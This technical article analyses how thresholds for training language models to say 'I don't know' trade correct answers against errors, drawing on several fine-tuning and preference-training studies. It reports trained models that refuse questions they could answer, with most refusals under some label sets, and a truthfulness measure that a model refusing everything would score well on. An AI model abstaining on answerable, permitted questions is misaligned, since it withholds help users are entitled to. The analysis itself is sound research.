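Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. Its true accuracy is 1.0 on 300 of them, 0.8 on 150, 0.5 on 100, 0.2 on 150 and 0 on the other 300. If it answers everything, it gets 500 right and 500 wrong on average. The table shows the results at different thresholds if the labels have no noise and the model follows them perfectly.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at price 1/9 | Score at price 1 | Score at price 9 |
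|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 0 | 444 | 0 | −4,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 478 | 300 | −1,300 |
| 0.5 | 470 | 80 | 450 | 461 | 390 | −250 |
| 0.8 | 420 | 30 | 550 | 417 | 390 | 150 |
| 1.0 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Abstaining on the questions with an accuracy of 0 avoids 300 errors and loses no correct answers, so it is worthwhile whatever the penalty for an error. Abstaining on the 0.2 group as well avoids another 120 errors but loses 30 correct answers. Adding the 0.5 group avoids 50 more errors but loses 50 more correct answers, and adding the 0.8 group avoids only 30 more errors but loses 120 more correct answers.

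Abstaining on n questions that the model answers with accuracy p loses np correct answers and avoids n(1 − p) errors. The ratio of errors avoided to correct answers lost is (1 − p)/p, which is 4 for the 0.2 group, 1 for the 0.5 group and 1/4 for the 0.8 group. This ratio doesn't depend on n. If the 0.5 group had 400 questions instead of 100, abstaining on it would lose 200 correct answers and avoid 200 errors, so the ratio would still be 1.

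The choice of threshold matters more when more questions have accuracies near it. If this model had an accuracy of either 0 or 1 on every question, all thresholds above 0 would give the same split, and the price on wrong answers would be irrelevant. In the example, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.45 give the same split because no question has an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.5.

A threshold can be better than answering everything and still be too strict. Compared with answering everything, a threshold of 1.0 avoids 500 errors and loses 200 correct answers, which is a net gain if errors and correct answers weigh the same. But raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 loses four correct answers for every error it avoids and lowers the score from 390 to 300. A threshold of 0.1 also scores 300, but because it is too lenient, and the model still answers 150 questions that it usually gets wrong.

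Chow's paper gives a general relation for calculating the remaining errors from the abstentions alone. As the threshold rises from 0.5, the model would also abstain on 100 questions with an accuracy of 0.5, 150 with 0.8 and 300 with 1.0. Their expected errors are 50, 30 and 0, which add up to the 80 in the table. A developer who trusts the accuracies can therefore calculate the whole trade-off before training.

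### Stating the price in the question

No threshold in the table scores best at all three penalties, so a test that penalises errors without revealing the penalty rewards whichever model happens to have the right level of caution. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions. Each question would come with a confidence target t, and the model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

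They suggest targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for these, although their paper prints 2 for 0.75. A target of 0 is ordinary grading, where the model should always guess. Some exams have also deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT.

When the prompt states the target, one model can be the best at every target, because it can change its behaviour to match. The model in the example should answer 550 questions at a target of 0.25, 450 at 0.75 and 300 at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across targets, without asking the model for a probability. They want to add such targets to widely used benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, because models that guess would otherwise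 keep scoring higher on the benchmarks that developers care about most.

A model trained on a binary split is not given a confidence target to follow, since its labels already set one penalty for wrong answers. Training a model to follow a stated target has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that one earlier method put the target in the prompt but did not get the model to behave differently at different targets, and it proposes a new training method to fix this.

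### Four premises

The argument for setting the threshold at L/(1 + L) has four premises:

1. A question's sampled accuracy is the chance that the answer the user receives is right.
2. An error costs the same on every question.
3. An abstention is worth zero.
4. The trained model answers the questions labelled known, and new ones like them, and abstains on the rest.

If all four are true, no other threshold gives a higher expected score. In practice, all of them are only approximately true.

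### Does sampled accuracy give the chance of being right?

It does if the user receives one random answer, drawn with the same settings as the samples. With greedy answers, a question with high sampled accuracy can still get a wrong answer, or the reverse. The rule can still work on average if the share of greedy answers that are right roughly matches the sampled accuracy, so that about half are right among questions with a sampled accuracy of 0.5.

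A developer can check this by grouping the training questions by how many of their ten samples were correct and grading the greedy answers in each group. If a wrong answer loses as much as a correct answer gains, and 55% of the greedy answers are right in the group with four correct samples, the threshold should be 0.4 or lower rather than 0.5.

The same check corrects for sampling noise. In the population of 1,000, about 41 questions would have exactly one correct answer in ten samples, and 40 of them would come from the group with a true accuracy of 0.2. These questions are worth answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/5, even though their sampled accuracy of 0.1 suggests otherwise.

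A single threshold may not be enough if sampled accuracy is too high for some kinds of question and too low for others. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed this for Chow's rule, which is optimal only when the probabilities are exact. If a program overestimates its chances of being right on one class and underestimates them on another, the first class needs a higher threshold than the second.

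Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each class on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where two programs sorted pixels into five classes, such as carrots, potatoes and bare soil. At any given rejection rate up to 20%, both programs were more accurate with separate thresholds than with a single one. But the researchers set the thresholds using the test data, which favours a method with five adjustable numbers over a method with one.

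For language models, the equivalent would be a separate threshold for each dataset or type of question. If string matching rejects a fifth of the correct answers on one dataset because they use synonyms, a question with a true accuracy of 0.5 will have a sampled accuracy of about 0.4. A developer who wants a true threshold of 0.5 should therefore use 0.4 for that dataset.

### Do all errors cost the same?

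A wrong answer about a film's release date is usually harmless, but one about a drug dose can kill. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) can account for this difference because its rejection cost, and therefore its threshold, varies from case to case.

The penalty can also depend on which wrong answer the model gives. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that the rejection thresholds for two classes differ when the two kinds of error are penalized differently. If someone asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, the penalty might be 9 for a wrong "yes" and 1 for a wrong "no". The model should then be 90% sure before it answers "yes" but only 50% sure before it answers "no", whereas a split by sampled accuracy applies the same threshold to both.

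Setting the penalty for a wrong answer is the hard part. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is.

Using an average price makes the model abstain too often on some questions and too rarely on others. Suppose half of the questions are trivia with a price of 1 and half are medical with a price of 9, and the model is equally accurate on both. The average price is 5, which gives a threshold of 0.83. The model will then abstain on trivia questions that it gets right 70% of the time, giving up an average of 0.4 points on each. It will also answer medical questions that it gets right 85% of the time, losing an average of 0.5 points on each.

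Much abstention training uses TriviaQA. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer may be reasonable for trivia, but a model that learns this penalty from trivia may be no more cautious when it answers a medical question.

### Is an abstention worth zero?

Abstaining often has drawbacks. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives the examples of extra medical tests and of passing a caller to a customer representative, but adds that these are often more acceptable than an error. Abstaining can also be valuable if it sends the user to a better source.

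*Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a more general threshold that allows for this. In terms of values rather than costs, it is

(value of abstaining − value of an error) / (value of a correct answer − value of an error)

Suppose that a correct answer from a help desk's chatbot is worth 10 points, an error is worth −20, and passing the customer to a member of staff is worth 4. The threshold is then 24/30, or 0.8. Treating abstention as worth zero would have given 20/30, or 0.67. If no staff are available, and abstaining is worth −5 because the customer leaves annoyed, the threshold drops to 15/30, or 0.5. The same model should therefore be more cautious when staff are available than when they are not.

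The developer can treat an abstention as worth zero if they measure the other outcomes relative to it. With staff on duty, a correct answer gains 6 points over an abstention and an error loses 24, which is 4 times as much, so the original formula again gives 0.8. This only works if abstentions have the same value on every question, which they don't if the user can look up some answers in seconds and others not at all.

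The scores that researchers use to compare models also put a value on abstentions. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as an error, the hallucination rate counts it as a correct answer, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate counts it as halfway between the two. By the general formula, a model maximises accuracy by always answering, minimises hallucinations by answering only when certain, and maximises the difference by using a threshold of 0.5. A model that is wrong more often than right can therefore improve the difference by abstaining at random.

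### Does the model follow its labels?

Trained models often abstain on questions labeled as known. In reinforcement learning, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining did not reliably change coverage in the way predicted by treating the threshold as a penalty on wrong answers.

Even a model that learns well can only separate questions that look different to it. Suppose it can't distinguish 60 questions with an accuracy of 0.6 from 40 with an accuracy of 0. A threshold of 0.5 correctly labels the 60 "known" and the 40 "unknown", but a model that follows the majority label will answer all 100. It will get 36 right and 64 wrong, and so lose 28 points at a price of 1.

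The developer therefore has to check the chosen penalty for a wrong answer against the trained model's results. In the earlier invented results for 100 questions, training avoided 25 errors and lost 10 correct answers, so those abstentions were worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than 10/25, or 0.4, times the credit for a correct answer. To judge a higher threshold, the developer has to train a second model and compare the two. If the second model avoids 12 more errors but loses 18 more correct answers, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than 1.5 times the credit.

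## What happens when the threshold is raised

A developer can test the threshold's effect by labeling the same training questions at several thresholds, training a model on each set of labels and comparing the results. Cheng and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7b-chat, and Yang and colleagues with the 13-billion-parameter version. In both studies, models trained with higher thresholds abstained more, including on questions they could have answered. Cheng and colleagues also concluded that a higher threshold makes an assistant more truthful, but their evidence is weak because their measure of truthfulness tends to rise with the threshold whether or not the model gets better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

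### Ten thresholds on TriviaQA

Cheng and colleagues trained on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions and tested on 11,313. They sampled ten answers per question, which allows ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, and built a dataset for each threshold from the same questions. The target for a known question is one of the model's own correct answers, and the target for an unknown question is a fixed statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge.

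After training, each reply to a test question falls into one of four groups. An answer is either right or wrong, regardless of the question's label. An abstention is a success if the question is labelled unknown and a failure if it is labelled known. The truthful rate is the share of replies that are right answers or successful abstentions.

At the default threshold of 1.0, 45% of the test questions were labeled known for the 7-billion-parameter model and 55% were labeled unknown. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models at this threshold, each on labels based on its own sampled answers. The table shows percentages of all test questions.

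| Model size | Right | Wrong | Abstained, labelled unknown | Abstained, labelled known | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 74.8 |
| 13 billion | 33.9 | 7.2 | 41.4 | 17.5 | 75.4 |
| 70 billion | 57.8 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 10.8 | 80.6 |

The smallest model abstained on 84% of the questions labelled unknown, but also on 43% of those labelled known. Before training, it had answered every question labelled known correctly ten times out of ten. It answered only 35% of the test questions, and 17% of those answers were wrong.

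As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the share of right answers fell, the share of successful abstentions rose, and the truthful rate went up. The share of questions labelled unknown necessarily rose too. At a threshold of 0.1, that share was probably about 15% for the 7-billion-parameter model, roughly half the 31% that its greedy answers got wrong in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

### A measure that moves with the threshold

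The test questions also need labels, because the truthful rate depends on them. Cheng and colleagues almost certainly relabelled the test questions at each threshold. They treat these questions as part of each dataset, and the test file in the study's code repository, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, has the threshold in its name.

Raising the threshold labels more questions as unknown, so more abstentions can count as truthful. If a model abstains on every question, its truthful rate equals the share of questions labelled unknown, which would rise from about 15% at a threshold of 0.1 to 55% at 1.0. The truthful rate of a model that never abstains is simply its accuracy, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

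Suppose a developer trains the model from the earlier 1,000-question example at three thresholds, and each version follows its labels perfectly. The developer then scores each version with three sets of test labels.

| Trained at | Truthful rate, test labels at 0.1 | Test labels at 0.5 | Test labels at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 92% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 75% | 100% |

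The model trained at a threshold of 1.0 answers 300 questions, all correctly, and abstains on 700. Its truthful rate is 100% if the test labels mark all 700 as unknown, but 60% if they use a threshold of 0.1, because 400 of its abstentions then count as failures. Any fixed set of test labels favours the model trained at the matching threshold. If the test labels change with the training labels, the three models score 80%, 92% and 100%, so the strictest threshold looks best.

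A model that follows its labels perfectly never abstains on a question labelled known. Its only failures are wrong answers, and raising the threshold can only reduce those, so the truthful rate can't show that a threshold is too strict. In this example, the scores given earlier show that 1.0 is too strict if a wrong answer loses as much as a correct answer gains.

Cheng and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter models on Natural Questions, where 75.4% of the questions were labelled unknown at a threshold of 1.0. A model that refused every question would therefore have had a truthful rate of 75.4%, higher than the 72.3% reached by the best of their trained models.

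On TriviaQA, a more useful comparison is with a model that never abstains. Yang and colleagues measured the original models' accuracy at 69% for 7 billion parameters, 74% for 13 billion and 85% for 70 billion. After training, the truthful rate was about 6 points above these figures for the smallest model, 2 points above for the middle one and 4 points below for the largest. The gaps are approximate, because Yang and colleagues used a grader that accepts more phrasings than string matching does. Still, the gaps cast doubt on Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are better at telling known questions from unknown ones, because a larger model gets a higher truthful rate simply by knowing more.

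The same accuracy figure suggests that many of the successful abstentions replaced correct answers. If the original 7-billion-parameter model got 31% of the test questions wrong, then at most 31 of the 46 points of successful abstentions were avoided errors. At least 15 points would then come from questions that the model used to answer correctly with greedy decoding but got wrong in at least one of ten samples. A stricter grader would lower this 15-point minimum.

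Cheng and colleagues also report an F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were on unknown questions with the share of unknown questions it refused. This score rose with the threshold as well, but it has the same weakness. A model that refuses everything has a refusal F1 of 2u/(1 + u), where u is the share of questions labelled unknown, so it scores 0.26 when u is 15% and 0.71 when u is 55%.

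### Preference training on the same labels

Fine-tuning shows the model only the reply it should give, so it never directly shows that abstaining on a known question is worse than answering it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

They first fine-tuned a model on half of the dataset and sampled its replies to the questions in the other half. For a known question, they paired a correct answer with an abstention and preferred the answer. For an unknown question, they paired an abstention with a wrong answer and preferred the abstention. DPO then minimises this loss for each pair:

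−log σ( β · [ log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply, l is the rejected one, P is a reply's probability under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability under the fine-tuned model that training started from. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β was 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. For example, suppose the starting model responds to a known question with the preferred answer with probability 0.3 and abstains, which is the rejected reply, with probability 0.6. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

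The table compares the methods at a threshold of 1.0 and adds always abstaining as a baseline. Two of the methods use a reward model, a second model trained on the same kind of pairs to score replies. In best-of-ten, the fine-tuned model samples ten replies and the reward model picks one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the reward model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

| Method | Right | Abstained, labelled unknown | Truthful rate | Truthful rate on Natural Questions |
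|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.4 |
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 |

DPO gave 10.7 points more right answers than fine-tuning and 7.6 points fewer successful abstentions. Some of the extra right answers may have come from questions labelled unknown. At a threshold of 1.0, a question with nine correct samples out of ten is labelled unknown, but a model that answers it will usually be right, and a right answer raises the truthful rate.

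On Natural Questions the order reversed, and fine-tuning beat DPO by 3.4 points. DPO still gave more right answers there (20.9% against 15.9%), but three quarters of the questions were labelled unknown, so its lost abstentions lowered the score more than the extra right answers raised it. Cheng and colleagues likewise attribute the drop to preference training encouraging the model to answer.

Exact figures are also available for DPO at two thresholds. With the same settings, the truthful rate was 72.4% at 0.5 and 77.9% at 1.0. These settings include a small amount of the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which Cheng and colleagues added because the model trained at 1.0 sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed abstention sentence that their grader looked for. Without this loss, that model's rate fell to 66.1%, while the rate of the model trained at 0.5, which didn't have this problem, rose to 74.3%.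 Raising the threshold therefore gained 5.5 points with equal settings and 3.6 points with the best settings for each, though at least some of the gain could come from the change in test labels.

The study's headline figure, that Llama-2-7b-chat can tell whether it knows the answer to up to 78.96% of the test questions, comes from best-of-ten sampling. This method generates ten responses to each question and uses a second model to choose one. OpenMOSS breaks the results down into 38.37% right answers, 40.59% abstentions on unknown questions, 11.53% abstentions on known questions and 9.51% wrong answers.

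Best-of-ten has the highest truthful rate, but a developer who chose a threshold of 1.0 because errors are very harmful should prefer plain fine-tuning. Best-of-ten gives 9.8 points more right answers and 3.5 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if an error does less than 2.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Requiring all ten samples to be correct corresponds to a ratio of about 14. At that ratio, both models would do worse than one that never answers, since the fine-tuned model gives only 4.8 right answers for each wrong one and best-of-ten gives 4.0. String matching probably exaggerates the errors somewhat, but a threshold of 1.0 still did not produce a model that answers only when it is almost certain to be right.

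### A threshold of 0.1

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. Their binary method, Absolute, trains the model to answer a known question with one of its correct samples and to respond to an unknown question with an apology for not being able to provide an answer. The prompt included permission to decline in both training and testing.

They compared each trained model's answers with the original model's greedy answers to 9,960 test questions. Prudence and over-conservativeness are the measures introduced earlier. Accuracy here counts any reply that contains the right answer, even if the model also expresses doubt.

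| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Prompt only | 33.77 | 12.50 | 64.70 |
| Binary method, threshold 0.1 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 71.30 |

The binary method did better than the prompt alone on all three measures, but the model it trained abstained on fewer than half of the questions it couldn't answer. Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions asking who wrote a particular 2023 scientific paper that the model couldn't know about. The binary-trained model declined an even smaller share of these, 34%, whereas models trained with their graded methods declined at least 80%. The binary-trained model also declined 8% of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly.

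The model's abstentions also lost more correct answers per avoided error than its labels would have. Out of 100 TriviaQA questions, the original model got about 74 right and 26 wrong. An over-conservativeness of 9.94% means the abstentions lost about 7.3 correct answers, and a prudence of 47.70% means they avoided at most 12.5 errors, fewer than two for each correct answer lost. They are worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is at least 0.58 times the reward for a correct answer. With a threshold of 0.1, a model that followed its labels would have avoided at least nine errors for each correct answer it lost, so a penalty of 1/9 of the reward would have been enough.

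With a threshold of 1.0, the 7-billion-parameter model of Cheng and colleagues answered too many questions, given the penalty for wrong answers that this threshold implies. With a threshold of 0.1, it abstained on too many questions it could have answered correctly. The threshold changed how often the model abstained, but both versions seem to have learned only an approximation of the labeling rule, and neither chose when to abstain as precisely as its labels did.

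When Yang and colleagues raised the threshold, prudence and over-conservativeness both rose. These scores are better evidence about the model's behaviour than the truthful rate, because they depend on what the original model got right, which the threshold doesn't change. So the extra abstentions avoided more errors but also lost more correct answers.

Yang and colleagues combine the two measures in an honesty score, the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. The binary method scored 68.9. A model that abstains at random scores 50 however often it abstains, because both measures rise equally. Unlike the truthful rate, this score doesn't rise just because a model abstains more often.

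The score implicitly gives more weight to avoiding an error than to keeping a correct answer. Per 100 questions, prudence is a share of about 26 wrong answers and over-conservativeness is a share of about 74 right ones, so avoiding one error raises the score 74/26, or about 2.8, times as much as losing one correct answer lowers it. With a weight of 2.8, the formula for the best threshold gives 0.74, the same as the original model's accuracy. If the model followed its labels, a threshold of 0.1 would be far too low by the group's own score.

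### Why the groups chose opposite defaults

Cheng and colleagues worry most about factual errors that users can't easily detect. They call the truthful rate their most important measure because they take it to be the chance that a user receives a truthful reply. On that view, an abstention on a question with nine correct samples is truthful, even if it's unhelpful. They accept that a low threshold makes the model more helpful because it then gives more correct answers.

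Yang and colleagues think an honest model must answer the questions it knows as well as admit when it doesn't know, so they measure over-conservativeness. They set the threshold at 0.1 so that the model would answer whenever it could be right at least once in ten attempts. They recommend a higher threshold when users care more about being able to trust the answers.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how harmful an error is, which neither group estimated. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained at a threshold of 1.0 abstained on 59% of the questions, while the one that Yang and colleagues trained at 0.1 abstained on at most 20%. The threshold can't explain all of this gap, because the studies also used different prompts, graders and learning rates, and one had about ten times as many training questions as the other.

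When training stops also affects how often a model abstains. Cheng and colleagues normally saved a copy of the model after each pass through the data and kept the one that did best on the validation questions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the copy with the lowest validation loss wrongly answered "I don't know" to many known questions, so they used the last copy.

### The mix of training examples changes too

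Raising the threshold changes both which questions have an abstention as their target and how many do. Cheng and colleagues kept every question at every threshold, so the share of abstentions in the training data grew with each increase. They noticed that models refused more as this share grew. A model trained on more abstentions could simply become less likely to answer any question, without getting better at recognizing which ones it gets wrong.

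Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of bias by using equal numbers of questions with right and wrong greedy answers. But at a threshold of 0.1, about half of the questions with wrong greedy answers were labeled known, so the final mix was about 75% known and 25% unknown.

The paper describes no further step to rebalance the data at higher thresholds. If it used the same 8,000 questions throughout, the unknown share must have grown as partly known questions changed labels. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate of how large that share could get. The model's greedy answers were right on 69% of questions, and 45% of questions passed the all-ten rule, so about two thirds of the questions with right greedy answers would pass. In a set where half the greedy answers are right, a threshold of 1.0 would then leave about a third of the questions known and two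 thirds unknown.

Cheng and colleagues also showed that the labels can push a model strongly towards refusal. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, which both had more unknown questions than Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Source of labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 28.6 | 6.0 | 65.4 | 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4 | 3.3 | 78.3 | 69.0 |
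| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9 | 1.7 | 89.4 | 61.9 |

With Baichuan's labels, the model refused almost nine questions in ten and gave fewer than a third as many right answers as with its own labels. The risk of its answers hardly changed, at 16% with Baichuan's labels and 17% with its own. However, Baichuan's labels also reflected what Baichuan knew rather than what the model knew, so the extra refusals can't be attributed to the mix alone.

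To isolate the effect of the threshold, a developer would have to label the questions first, then draw the same numbers of known and unknown questions at every threshold. The test should use one fixed standard, such as the original model's greedy answers, and compare the trained models' risk at the same coverage. Neither sweep did all of this, and both used models released in 2023. Zhang, Wang and colleagues experimented on newer models, but they varied the reward for abstaining rather than the labels.

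## Whether to keep, drop or relabel partly known questions

A threshold labels each partly known question as either known or unknown, even though the model answers it correctly only some of the time. A developer can instead treat these questions as a separate group and train the model to answer all of them, leave them all out, or train it to say "I don't know" to all of them. The evidence seems mixed, because models learned to answer best from questions they already got right some of the time, but learned when to abstain slightly better when those questions were left out.

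### SliCK's four categories

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how reliably a model answers them, a method they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions built from Wikidata facts. The model was a version of Google's PaLM 2-S that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

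Such a model needs examples of the expected format, so Gekhman and colleagues began each prompt with four solved questions of the same type (a few-shot prompt). They made ten prompts for each question, each with different random examples. With every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example, with the correct answer |
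|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

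MaybeKnown differs slightly in meaning from partly known. The ten greedy answers to a question can differ only because their prompts contain different examples. With some examples, the model answered that the capital of Toledo District was Belmopan, and with others, Punta Gorda. A HighlyKnown question can still have wrong samples. A WeaklyKnown question may have just one correct sample in 160. That is a sampled accuracy below 0.01, so ten samples would usually include no correct answer.

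The categories seem fairly accurate. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and 90 of the 100 rejected answers they checked were in fact wrong. After fine-tuning, their models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. However, the method takes a lot of computing, because sorting the whole dataset required generating more than 15 million answers.

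### What happens when a model trains on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer on sets of 6,142 questions that contained different shares of Unknown ones. The model learned the answers to Unknown questions much more slowly than the answers to other questions. Its accuracy on validation questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the other answers but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy.

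After 50 passes, the model had learned every answer in the training set, and test accuracy was lower when the set contained more Unknown questions. In a linear fit, test accuracy was about 0.8 points lower for every tenth of the training set that consisted of Unknown questions whose answers the model had learned, and about 0.7 points higher for every tenth that consisted of other questions whose answers it had learned. Both effects were less than half as large on types of question that were absent from training, so learning where unfamiliar places are can still make a model somewhat worse at naming the founder of a company.

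In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in newer models. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown questions, accuracy stayed high.

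One possible cause is that training on answers to unfamiliar questions teaches a model to guess, which was the argument behind R-Tuning. Another is that the new facts use up the model's limited storage. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds of facts completely. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while learning a million about places with codes for names lowered it by at most 4.

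Guessing or a lack of storage should have done similar damage in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with facts about things the model represents similarly. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model may start to place Milan there too. This is good evidence about why models lose facts they already had. It doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches them to guess on questions whose answers they never knew, because the test covered only facts the model knew beforehand.

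Two changes to training limited the damage. Self-distillation penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved after the first pass through the HighlyKnown questions. This cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens, also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

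### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Abstention training doesn't need to teach the model the facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by taking a training set in which half of the questions were Unknown and replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know".

| Targets for Unknown questions | Questions answered, at the best point | Accuracy on those | Questions answered, after 50 passes | Accuracy on those |
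|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 43.0% | 100% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 55.6% | 61.8% |

At the best point, the model trained to abstain gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the other model. It gave 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 times the credit for a right one. Long training also harmed it much less. This fits the interference explanation, because a model that learns to say "I don't know" has no new fact to store.

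These results support relabelling questions that a model never gets right in 170 attempts. They don't show what to do with partly known questions, because the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions kept their answers. Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of relabelling all partly known questions when they used a threshold of 1.0, and their model then abstained on many questions it could answer.

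### The case for keeping the middle

Gekhman and colleagues tested which questions are most useful for learning to answer. They trained a separate model on 6,142 questions from each category, and another on a mix with the dataset's natural proportions. All targets were correct answers. Except in the last column, the table shows accuracy in percent at the best point in training.

| Training questions | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | All test questions, after 50 passes |
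|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 41.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown questions gave results 3.1 points better than training on HighlyKnown ones, and about 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown test questions. This is probably because the model already gives the answers to HighlyKnown questions a high probability, so they add little to the loss and the model learns little from them. MaybeKnown questions give it practice in producing answers that it would otherwise produce only when prompted with the right examples.

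The natural mix did just as well as MaybeKnown questions alone at the best point in training, so a training set doesn't have to consist entirely of MaybeKnown questions. WeaklyKnown questions were worse training material than HighlyKnown ones, especially after long training, so the case for keeping partly known questions applies mainly to the MaybeKnown ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in other models in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They sampled answers at temperature 0.7 with several wordings of each fact, sorted the facts into five bands by sampled accuracy, and trained on 1,920 facts from one band at a time. The scores below are averages over test questions from all five bands, weighted equally.

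| Sampled accuracy of the training facts | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | 52.7 | 51.0 |
| Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 57.5 | 54.9 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| Above 0.75 | 53.9 | 51.8 |

Facts with a sampled accuracy from 0.25 to 0.5 were the best training material for both models, and also on topics absent from training. In the table, facts with an accuracy above 0 but no higher than 0.25 were again slightly worse than the best-known facts, and facts the model never got right were far worse.

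Ye and colleagues also found that training on 240 facts gave better results than training on 1,920, whichever band the facts came from. When LLaMA-3-8B was trained on facts it never got right, the larger set lowered the score by nearly 9 points. Dropping questions from a training set can therefore help simply because it makes the set smaller.

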